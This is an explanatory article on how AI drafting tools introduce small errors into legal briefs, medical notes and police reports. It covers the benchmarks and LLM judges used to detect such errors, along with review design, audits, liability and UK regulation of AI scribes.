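| Wrong page | 830 F.3d at 514 | 830 F.3d at 511 | Open the case at that page |
| Altered quotation | "falls within those carve-outs" | "resides within those exclusions" | Compare the quotation with the case, word for word |

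A wrong case name or volume number in a citation is fairly easy to catch because each identifies the case independently. A wrong word in a quotation is harder to catch because the citation can be correct and the sentence can still read well. For example, a brief might misquote a statute's "the court may award costs" as "the court shall award costs", which turns a choice into an obligation.

Software can also damage a quotation that a lawyer copied correctly, because a program that edits a whole brief for style may reword the quotations too. Social Science Space's *A Status Check on Hallucinated Case Law Incidents* (2026) points out that the tools involved in reported incidents include Grammarly, so even automated proofreading carries some risk.

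Liu and colleagues gave 92 drafting requests to eight generations of ChatGPT and checked more than 8,000 citations. They counted a citation as wrong if the case didn't exist or the name and number belonged to different cases. The error rate fell from about 25% in early versions to 1.23% with the best version of GPT-4o in 2024, then rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1. If the errors were independent, a brief with 20 citations would contain at least one wrong citation about 22% of the time at GPT-4o's rate and 74% at GPT-5.1's. GPT-5.1 is no longer current, and the test didn't count altered quotations.

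### What the Charlotin database counts

Counts of such incidents usually come from Damien Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of decisions in which a court found or implied that somebody had relied on material invented by AI. It also includes a few decisions in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. The database contained about 712 decisions in late December 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) reports a total of 2,203 by October 2026, including 1,264 from 2026.

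People without lawyers account for most of the American entries. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, counted 885 entries for them and 587 involving lawyers.

In 933 of the 2,203 matters, or 42%, somebody cited a real authority for something it didn't support. Demir tested one way this might happen. He gave ten AI models passages from court opinions and asked them which of several holdings (statements of what a court decided) belonged with a citation. In 1,670 of the 5,314 passages, he had replaced the right holding with a similar one from another case, so the correct answer was "none of these". The six ordinary language models still picked a holding in 38% to 86% of these passages. Some lawyers may get the same kind of near match when they ask a model for a case to support a point.

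Of the 50 decisions that Charlotin's database lists for 4 to 17 November 2025, 15 (30%) involved false quotations, and five of those had no other kind of error listed. Thirty-nine of the 50 involved something wholly invented, usually a case. These figures cover only two weeks, so the overall share could be quite different. The false-quotation category also combines quotations that have one wrong word with quotations that are entirely invented, so it can't be used to calculate a rate for single-word errors.

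The database probably misses most small corruptions. A judge becomes suspicious when a search for an invented case finds nothing, but a slightly misquoted case is real and on the right subject, so someone has to read it closely to notice that a word has changed.

### Errors that got past a law firm's review

In April 2026 the prestigious American law firm Sullivan & Cromwell apologised to a bankruptcy judge in New York for AI errors in an emergency motion. Above the Law's *Sullivan & Cromwell Files Emergency 'Please Don't Sanction Us For All These AI Hallucinations' Letter* (2026) reports that the firm listed about 40 corrections to the motion and related documents. The errors included wrong page and volume numbers and quotations that weren't in the cited cases. The Global Legal Post's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises for AI hallucinations in letter to US court* reports that the motion also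 misquoted the Bankruptcy Code and that the opposing lawyers raised the errors.

The firm required two training courses on AI and told lawyers in its manual to "trust nothing and verify everything". It admitted that the people who prepared the motion hadn't followed its AI policy. Its separate citation review also missed both the AI errors and others that people had apparently made. In the traditional version of such a review, according to Above the Law, a junior lawyer checks every citation against the printed cases, and then a more senior lawyer does the same. Anyone who did that could hardly have missed a quotation that wasn't in the case. The reviewers probably read the motion without opening every source, or ran out of time before an urgent filing.

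Judges have also issued orders with AI errors. In 2025 two federal judges, Henry Wingate in Mississippi and Julien Neals in New Jersey, withdrew orders that their staff had prepared with AI. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges' Responses Owning Up to AI Use* lists errors in the two orders, including misquoted state law, references to people who weren't in the case and fake quotations attributed to defendants.

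These rulings are poor evidence of how well careful readers catch errors, because neither went through the judge's usual review, according to Reuters (2025). Wingate's was an early draft. ABA Journal's *2 federal judges reveal AI use by staff members led to error-riddled opinions* says that several lawyers would normally have reviewed it, and that litigants pointed out the errors in both rulings. Charlotin's entry shows that Colombia's Supreme Court quashed a judge's order in November 2025 after finding two false quotations from case law.

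### Tests of whether language models notice small changes

Researchers have planted errors like these in real documents to test whether language models can find them. The largest such test for contracts is CLAUSE, which Roy Choudhury, Chandramouli and colleagues (2025) describe in *Better Call CLAUSE*. They used a language model to alter more than 7,500 American contracts in five ways: making a term vague, omitting something, using a defined term inconsistently, breaking the structure or cross-references, and inserting a contradiction. Each kind of change had one version that conflicted with another part of the contract and one that conflicted with the law. Some changes were probably as small as one word, but many were larger, and the results don't separate them.

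In the simplest task, four models had to label each contract as containing a discrepancy or not. On one of the two contract collections, Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 95.8% of the contracts in which an omission conflicted with the rest of the text. However, its accuracy was only 49.8%, which, together with its other scores, implies that it also flagged about 95% of the unaltered contracts.

The other models had lower false alarm rates but missed more of the altered contracts. On the same collection, Gemini 2.0 Flash was right between 46% and 55% of the time, depending on the kind of change, and GPT-4o-mini between 32% and 36%. Since about half the contracts were unaltered, random guessing would have been right about 50% of the time. Some of the false alarms may have identified real inconsistencies, because real contracts contain plenty that nobody planted. All four models are well behind current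 ones, so the scores are little evidence of how well the tools a law firm could buy today would perform.

The citation benchmark by Liu and colleagues comes closer to testing for single-word errors. It contains 1,000 excerpts from real appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before lawyers had tools like ChatGPT. The researchers planted errors in half of the excerpts and added 300 statements by language models about what cases had decided. They created misquotations by having a model replace one or two words with synonyms.

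They tested the models on 390 of the 1,300 excerpts. GPT-5 found 58.2% of the errors when it had only the excerpt, and 84.4% when it could search legal databases and the web. With searching, its results varied greatly by type of error:

| Planted error | Share GPT-5 found |
|---|---|
| One or two words changed in a quotation | 95.2% |
| A case misdescribed | 83.2% |
| Wrong page number | 52.8% |

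The high score for quotations is encouraging, because comparing a quotation with its source is tedious for a person and fairly simple for software that can open the source. The synonyms didn't change the meaning, so the benchmark didn't test quotations missing a "not", but a word-for-word comparison should find those just as well. Weaker models found only around half of the misquotations and misdescribed cases.

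GPT-5 also raised many false alarms; only 40.8% of the passages it flagged contained a planted error. For Claude Code, a commercial agent running Claude Opus 4.8, the figure was 76.1%, but it found only 62.8% of the errors. About a quarter of the benchmark's citations contained an error. The share should be much lower in a carefully prepared brief, so a larger proportion of the warnings would be false.

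Poor access to case law caused some of the mistakes. About a fifth of the court opinions that the models retrieved had no usable text or lacked page numbers, which often appear only in paid databases. Some genuine cases were missing from CourtListener, the free database the models searched, and GPT-5 wrongly flagged a quarter of the citations to those cases. But GPT-5 and the other models also found more than ten citation errors that the researchers hadn't planted, which the lawyers who wrote the briefs had made years before they could have used AI.

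## Checking drafts with software and organising their review

GPT-5 compared the altered quotations with their source, but a program that follows fixed rules can often do this kind of comparison without a language model. Such a program gives the same answer every time, and anyone can see why it flagged a passage.

### A fixed-rule check of a four-line note

The program first extracts the risky items from the source and the draft: numbers with their units, drug names, frequencies, sides of the body, negated findings and, in legal documents, the names of the parties. It converts them to a standard form, so that "0.5 g" matches "500 mg" and "denies chest pain" matches "no chest pain". It then looks in the source for each item from the draft, and finally checks every dose against a table of permitted ranges.

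Suppose it checks this hypothetical note about a patient with rheumatoid arthritis and diabetes:

| The doctor said | Transcript | Draft | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The scan showed no new lesions" | The same | "Scan showed new lesions" | Alarm: only the transcript has "no" |
| "Methotrexate 15 mg once a week" | The same | "Methotrexate 15 mg once a day" | Two alarms: the frequencies differ, and the table allows only weekly doses for arthritis |
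| "Insulin glargine, 8 units at night" | "80 units" | "80 units" | No alarm |
| "Her left knee hurts, the right one is fine" | The same | "Pain in right knee" | No alarm |

The speech recogniser made the insulin error, so comparing the draft with the transcript doesn't catch it. The table doesn't catch it either, because it has to allow 80 units for the patients who take that much. Comparing the dose with the patient's last prescription would reveal the tenfold increase.

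The program misses the knee error because the transcript contains both "right" and "left". To catch it, the program would have to identify which knee hurts, and people phrase that in more ways than a list of rules can cover. The same problem occurs with "lessor" and "lessee", since a lease normally contains both words, and when a doctor says "fifty, sorry, fifteen".

The program will also raise false alarms. If the doctor says "two 500 mg tablets" and the draft has "1 g", the program will flag a mismatch unless it has a rule for multiplying the number of tablets by their strength.

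Another approach is to stop the model from writing the numbers. In 2023 Lucas Torroba Hennigen and colleagues had language models write placeholders that pointed to entries in a table, and ordinary software then filled in the values. The model can still point to the wrong entry, but it can't miscopy a digit. Readers checked the text about 20% faster because each value linked back to its place in the table. Axon's police software does something a little similar, using what officers have entered in a report's other fields when it generates a draft. Axon's *Draft One User Guide* therefore recommends that officers fill in those fields first.

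### What LLM judges notice

An LLM judge is a language model that reads the source and the draft and reports errors in the draft, so it could work out which knee hurts. In a companion study to their census of three scribes, Fox and colleagues measured how well such judges perform. They built 500 pairs of notes, each with one note that agreed with its transcript and a copy with one error. In 298 pairs the copy lacked a fact, such as an allergy, and in 202 it had something added or altered.

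The team tried eight versions of a judge. Some checked only whether the transcript supported the note, and others also checked whether anything important was missing. Some answered yes or no, and others gave a score from 0 to 10. The team asked each judge either once or eight times. The main measure, paired discrimination, is the share of pairs in which the judge gives the flawed note the lower score. Ties count as half, and guessing would score 0.5.

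The eight versions scored 0.79 to 0.94 on added or altered content but only 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions. The judge that the researchers' own company uses did no better on omissions, scoring 0.52. Two of the versions showed the same gap when the team ran them on a Gemini model.

A dropped "no" is a missing word, but it probably belongs with the alterations because it leaves a false statement in the note that the judge can compare with the transcript. When an allergy is left out, the note contains no statement to compare.

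Paired discrimination also overstates how useful the judges would be in a hospital, which has only one version of each note. The best of the scoring judges flagged 8.3% of the notes with an omission and 6.5% of the clean ones. One yes-or-no judge flagged 42.3% and 32.1% respectively, so neither would be much use in a clinic.

The researchers had these judges answer without first reasoning step by step, a low-compute setting chosen to reflect ordinary practice. In a smaller test, letting a simple judge reason at length raised its score on omissions from 0.57 to 0.67, so the lack of reasoning explains part of the weakness.

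### Listing the facts and checking each one

"Is anything missing?" is hard for the judge to answer because there is no particular sentence to examine. Fox and colleagues got better results by splitting the question into steps. One model lists the medically important facts in the transcript, about 39 per consultation, without seeing the note. A second step removes weak items from the list and grades the rest by severity. The judge then looks for each fact in the note, and the software flags the note if a critical fact is absent. This method flagged 24.6% of the notes that had an omission and 2.7% of the clean notes.

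An automatic search for better prompts independently produced one based on the same idea, in which a single model lists the facts and then checks them. When allowed to reason at sufficient length, that model flagged 36.9% of the notes with an omission and 6.2% of the clean ones. This method costs about 5 cents a note, compared with 45 cents for the longer procedure, but it gives only a score. The longer procedure names the missing fact, so the doctor knows what to look up.

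How useful these alarms are depends on how common omissions are. In the census, 87 of the 565 notes had a verified omission, which is 154 in every 1,000. The longer procedure would then produce

$$154 \times 0.246 \approx 38 \text{ correct flags} \qquad 846 \times 0.027 \approx 23 \text{ false flags}$$

and miss 116 omissions. The table repeats the calculation for the single prompt and for real notes from the census.

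| Method | Notes tested | Correct flags per 1,000 | False flags per 1,000 | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-by-fact procedure | Constructed | 38 | 23 | 62% |
| Single prompt | Constructed | 57 | 52 | 52% |
| Fact-by-fact procedure | Real scribe notes | 80 | 190 | 30% |
| Single prompt | Real scribe notes | 131 | 374 | 26% |
| Single prompt, new threshold | Real scribe notes | 50 | 44 | 53% |

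With the original thresholds, both methods flagged far more of the real notes than of the test notes, because scribes leave out many more facts than the researchers had removed. Some of the "false" flags may point to real omissions that the strict census did not count. After the team reset the threshold using the real notes, the single prompt became usable again, but it found only about a third of the omissions. A hospital would need people to check a sample of its own notes before it could set the threshold.

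When an error is rarer, a larger share of the flags are false. If only 10 notes in 1,000 had an omission, the longer procedure would produce two or three correct flags and about 27 false ones, even at its original false alarm rate. Doctors would soon learn to dismiss the flags.

When the note mentioned the missing fact under another heading, the longer procedure caught none of 57 such omissions and the single prompt caught four. The longer procedure was also poor at detecting added or altered content, so a hospital would need to run an ordinary judge alongside it.

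*MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* uses the same idea but has clinicians choose the important facts. A majority vote of several models then determines whether each summary includes them. The models' agreement with a panel of seven physicians was 0.81, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.67 for a single expert. The clinicians' list should be more sensible than a model's, but somebody has to write one for every patient, so the method suits testing a product better than checking every note.

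### MEDEC, a test without a source

The judges in these experiments had a source to consult, but MEDEC, a public benchmark for finding errors in medical text, gives them only the text. *A Systematic Analysis of Large Language Models with RAG-enabled Dynamic Prompting* (Ahmed, Jerome and colleagues, 2025) describes the benchmark's 3,848 texts, which come from exam questions and hospital notes. Each is either correct or contains one error that a clinically trained annotator inserted. In one text, the diagnosis is "aortic stenosis", a narrowed heart valve, although the examination points to "hypertrophic cardiomyopathy", a thickened heart muscle. Changing the name of the condition corrects that error, but nearly half the errors in the benchmark concern how doctors managed the patient, and those can need a longer correction.

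*Importance of Prompt Optimisation for Error Detection in Medical Notes* (Myles, Schrempf and Harris-Birtill, 2026) compares models with the two doctors who took the original test. About half the texts contain an error, so guessing would score roughly 50%.

| Reader | Texts classified correctly |
|---|---|
| First doctor | 79.6% |
| Second doctor | 71.6% |
| GPT-5, standard prompt | 66.9% |
| GPT-5, optimised prompt | 78.5% |
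| Claude Sonnet 4.5, standard prompt | 65.8% |

A model optimised the prompt by repeatedly reading GPT-5's mistakes on training examples and rewriting the instructions. The gain of almost 12 points means two hospitals could buy the same model and get quite different results with different prompts. GPT-5 still did better on the exam questions (81.6%) than on the hospital notes (72.9%), which matter more here.

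Newer models do much better. In *MExAS*, Zhang, Roth and Wolfson (2026) combined some of MEDEC's texts with many more that they made from medical exam questions. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both found every error in a set of 100 texts, half of which contained one. Of the texts each model flagged, 98% of Claude Opus 5.5's and 88% of GPT-6 Astra's had an error. However, the researchers left out errors in treatments and drugs, so this result doesn't show how well the models would find a wrong dose.

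The same models then searched collections of about 2,300 texts, of which only 4% had an error. They still found about 96% of the errors, but only 47% to 60% of their flags were correct. Much of this drop in accuracy occurred because errors were rare. Opus 5.5 had earlier flagged one of 50 correct texts, and at that rate about a third of its flags in a collection like this would be false. More than half were false, perhaps because it had a smaller model, Haiku 5.5, do most of the reading. Some flags were also counted as false because the answer key was wrong. Another model reviewed 100 of the flags counted as false and agreed with 48 of them.

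A benchmark without sources also can't test for errors that only the source would reveal, such as "80 units" for "8 units".

### Checking a draft against the patient's record

*VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) checks a summary against the patient's earlier notes. The software splits the summary into simple statements, searches the record for the most relevant facts and uses a language model to classify each statement as supported, contradicted or not addressed by the record. One summary gave worsening septic shock as the reason doctors had put a patient on a ventilator, but the software found nursing notes that gave a planned procedure as the reason.

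Clinicians labelled 13,290 statements about 100 hospital patients, with three clinicians judging each statement. This took 1,618 hours, or about two and a half minutes per judgement. The software agreed with the final labels up to 92.7% of the time, while the clinicians agreed with one another at most 88.5% of the time. Such software is attractive because it is fast. *Artificial Authority*, a review of LLM judges in healthcare, cites a test in which an LLM judge assessed a summary in 22 seconds, while physicians took about ten minutes.

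Most of that agreement was on statements that were plainly right. Among statements that at least one clinician had labelled "not supported", which matter most when looking for errors, the clinicians agreed only 31% to 34% of the time.

A check against the record is also unreliable where the record is wrong, including where doctors have copied a mistake from note to note. If a doctor starts a new drug today, the record can't show whether the dose in the draft is right.

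### Links, highlights and retyped doses

Software can make a sentence easier to check without judging whether it is correct. A link from each sentence to the matching few seconds of audio lets a doctor hear "8 units" without searching the recording. Such links should help most with speech-recognition errors, but there seems to be no published trial of how many wrong words clinicians catch with them.

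Highlighting has been tested for longer, with mixed results. In 2008 Keith Vertanen and Per Ola Kristensson had people correct dictated text in which the words with the speech recogniser's lowest confidence scores were underlined in red. People found significantly more of the underlined errors than they did without underlining, but fewer of the errors that were not underlined. Underlining made them no faster or more accurate overall.

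Spelling and grammar checkers can have the same effect. Dennis Galletta and colleagues at the University of Pittsburgh had 33 students proofread a one-page business letter, some with Microsoft Word's coloured underlines. Without the underlines, students with high verbal test scores made 5 errors on average and the others made 12.3. With the underlines, the averages were 16 and 17. The high scorers lost nearly all of their advantage, apparently because they trusted the software instead of their own knowledge. The study was small, but its findings agree with the dictation result. Researchers have reported something similar in mammography, where readers missed more of the cancers that the software had failed to mark.

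Highlighting by model uncertainty can also miss errors because models often assign high probability to their mistakes. A speech recogniser that gives "fifty" a high probability may write it in place of a spoken "fifteen" without marking it as uncertain. In 2023 Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues tested highlighting on 30 programmers who were using AI-written code. Highlighting the least probable tokens gave them no benefit, but they worked faster and made better-targeted edits when the highlights showed tokens that a separate model predicted they would change.

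A scribe could instead highlight by risk class, marking every dose, drug name, negation and side of the body, however confident the model is. The reviewer would then have a definite list to check. But the reviewer would pay less attention to a diagnosis outside the list, and highlighting thirty items in a note may help little more than highlighting none.

Highlights are also easy to ignore, so some systems make the user confirm an item before going on. Clicking to confirm works poorly. A 2006 review by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. Typing works better. In a trial with more than 4,000 clinicians, Jason Adelman and colleagues (2013) found that making clinicians click to confirm the patient's identity cut orders for the wrong patient by 16%, and making them type the patient's initials, sex and age cut such orders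 by 41%.

A scribe could use the same method by leaving each new dose blank for the doctor to fill in. The doctor then has to remember or look up the number before seeing the software's version, and the software can compare the two. Entering the dose this way is a far more independent check than ticking a box beside "80 units". It takes a few seconds per drug, so it makes sense for insulin, methotrexate and opioids but probably not for every paracetamol prescription.

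### Planted errors

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU, 2024) doubts that all police officers will review their AI drafts carefully. Departments can have Draft One insert obvious errors into the drafts as a safeguard against careless review.

Airport security uses a similar method. Scanners occasionally add the image of a fake weapon to a real bag, and the software tells the screener afterwards that it was fake. A laboratory study gives the method some support. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reported in 2007 that people searching for rare targets missed fewer after short bursts in which targets were common and they learned whether each answer was right. The effect might carry over to documents, but nobody seems to have published a test of whether planting errors in officers' drafts helps them catch more real ones, or a count of how many departments turn the setting on.

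The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2025) found that Axon had told a Colorado police department about a bug that, on at least three occasions, let officers bypass safeguards meant to stop them from submitting police reports unread.

Planted errors can also measure how well people review. Suppose a hospital plants 50 realistic errors in drafts over a month, and the doctors find 30 of them, a detection rate *d* of 60%. The doctors also correct 12 genuine errors. If genuine errors are just as hard to spot, the number still in the notes is about

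$$12 \times \frac{1-d}{d} = 12 \times \frac{0.4}{0.6} = 8$$

With only 50 planted errors, the true detection rate could easily be anywhere from 46% to 72%, so the 8 is a rough figure.

The estimate is reliable only if the planted errors are realistic. If they are as obvious as an officer turning into a frog, the doctors will find all 50, *d* will be 1, and the formula will give zero remaining errors, however many real errors like "80 units" they missed. Removing an obvious planted error shows that an officer skimmed the report, which is still useful to know, but not that they checked it against the recording.

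A realistic planted error is dangerous if it reaches the patient's record, so the software must remove it first, even if the doctor signs the draft without noticing it or the system crashes halfway through. Hospitals can avoid this risk by planting errors in practice notes about fictitious patients, but doctors would probably read those more carefully than usual.

### Sampling audits and what to keep

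A hospital can also audit its real notes by having someone compare a random sample with the recordings. Rare errors need a large sample. If 1% of signed notes contain a wrong dose, the chance that an auditor finds none in 300 notes is

$$0.99^{300} \approx 5\%$$

A clean sample of 300 notes makes an error rate above 1% unlikely, but doesn't rule out a rate of one in 200. Listening to 300 ten-minute consultations takes 50 hours. The auditor could save time by listening only to the passages about medicines and test results, or by sampling more notes from the riskiest clinics.

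The sample has to include notes that the checking software passed. In the calculation for the fact-by-fact procedure, an auditor who looked only at flagged notes would examine 61 notes and never learn about the 116 omissions the procedure had missed.

If a hospital keeps the recording, the first draft and the signed text, an audit can measure the software's error rate and the share of its errors that the reviewer corrected.

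Police reports written with Axon's Draft One are hard to audit because the software keeps little record of how they were drafted. EFF found that Axon kept no first drafts and that the logs recorded little more than whether an officer had requested a draft and signed the acknowledgement. Police in Lafayette, Indiana, couldn't produce a list of the reports written with the software. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, found more than 3,000 from about four months, but only because it required a disclosure at the end of each report and could search for the words "Draft One".

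Privacy is a good reason to delete medical recordings early. A consultation can include things that the patient would never want stored, and a large archive of recordings would attract thieves. But a patient who gets the letter a week later may need the audio to prove an error. Keeping the recording for a month or two would give most patients time to read the letter and complain. Keeping the first draft is less of a privacy problem, because it contains little that isn't already in the note.

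### Who answers for a wrong word

In medicine, the person who signs a document is usually responsible for it. Brady (2026), in *Why AI scribes are a malpractice risk, according to experts*, reports that clinicians remain liable for mistakes in AI-drafted notes. By September 2026 there were no public malpractice cases involving AI scribes, but Bill Satterwhite, a doctor and lawyer quoted in the article, says this "doesn't mean there are zero". Many claims settle privately. Others can also be held responsible. After the fatal insulin dose in Alabama, the jury held the hospital and the transcription companies responsible, and nobody found the doctor at fault.

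Lawyers make a similar promise when they sign a court filing. Under Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, the signature certifies that the lawyer has made a reasonable inquiry into the facts and the law. A lawyer who checked every quotation but missed one changed word would therefore probably escape punishment, while one who never opened the cases would not.

Some judges require lawyers to file a certificate about AI. In 2023 Brantley Starr, a federal judge in Texas, began requiring lawyers to certify either that they hadn't used generative AI or that a person had checked its text against printed reports or a traditional legal database. The federal appeals court above him considered a similar rule and decided against it in 2024. An extra certificate may remind a lawyer to check, but Rule 11 already covers failure to do so. The certificate mainly adds a description of the check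 required, which is more useful than a general promise of accuracy.

The companies that make the software face less regulation. On 29 July 2026 the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices in Britain, explained when an AI scribe counts as a medical device. According to the MHRA's *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026), this depends on the product's intended purpose, including what the manufacturer claims in its advertising.

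| Product | Medical device? |
|---|---|
| Transcribes or summarises a consultation for a clinician to review | No |
| Drafts letters, or suggests codes for conditions that somebody named in the conversation | No |
| Writes the same summaries, but the maker claims that it guides diagnosis | Yes |
| Suggests diagnoses or treatments | Yes |
| Files notes and orders tests without a clinician's review | Yes |

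The MHRA says that unintended outputs don't by themselves change a product's purpose. An AI scribe that drops "null" from "null demyelination" can therefore fall outside medical device regulation, even though the error in effect gives the patient a new diagnosis.

### Relying on the signer or regulating the tool

The guidance pleased the technology industry and worried many doctors. *Ambient voice technology regulation*, by the British trade association techUK, argues that a scribe shouldn't face the same requirements as software that reads scans. It also notes that NHS organisations can still insist on buying only registered medical devices. NHS England told hospital leaders about the change the same day in a letter, *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026).

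The Royal College of Physicians (RCP) objects that regulators could treat two similar products differently because of how their makers market them. It also argues that a summary that influences diagnosis or treatment supports decisions "in all but name". BMJ Group's *AI scribes* reports dismay among doctors and patient advocates that the ruling relies on clinicians to judge the accuracy of products they are not trained to assess. *AVT* (2026), a summary by the law firm Mills & Reeve, reports that England's health safety investigator has opened an investigation.

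There is a good case for relying on the doctor who signs the note. The doctor was in the room, knows the patient and can correct the note the same day. Regulators are slow, and suppliers may change the model behind a scribe several times a year. If responsibility moved to the supplier, some doctors might check even less.

A signer can correct only the errors they notice, and in experiments physicians have missed between a fifth and two thirds of errors. Each signer also sees too few notes to judge the product well. If an AI scribe makes one dangerous error in every 500 notes, a GP who checks sixteen drafts a day will meet one about every six weeks and may not recognise it. The supplier handles notes from thousands of doctors and could detect the same error several times a day if anybody measured it. Asking a busy doctor to read carefully is not much stronger than a warning, which the MHRA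 treats as the weakest way to reduce a risk. It expects device makers to improve the design first.

Classifying every scribe as a medical device wouldn't automatically solve this, because in Britain makers of the lowest class of device declare for themselves that they meet the rules, and only higher classes need approval from an outside body. A more direct way to address single-word errors would be to require a standard test before sale and after every major update. The test would use recordings full of similar drug names, tenfold dose differences and easily missed negations, with published results for each. Large buyers could demand this without waiting for a regulator, as long as they give accuracy more weight than the 4% it had in Ontario.
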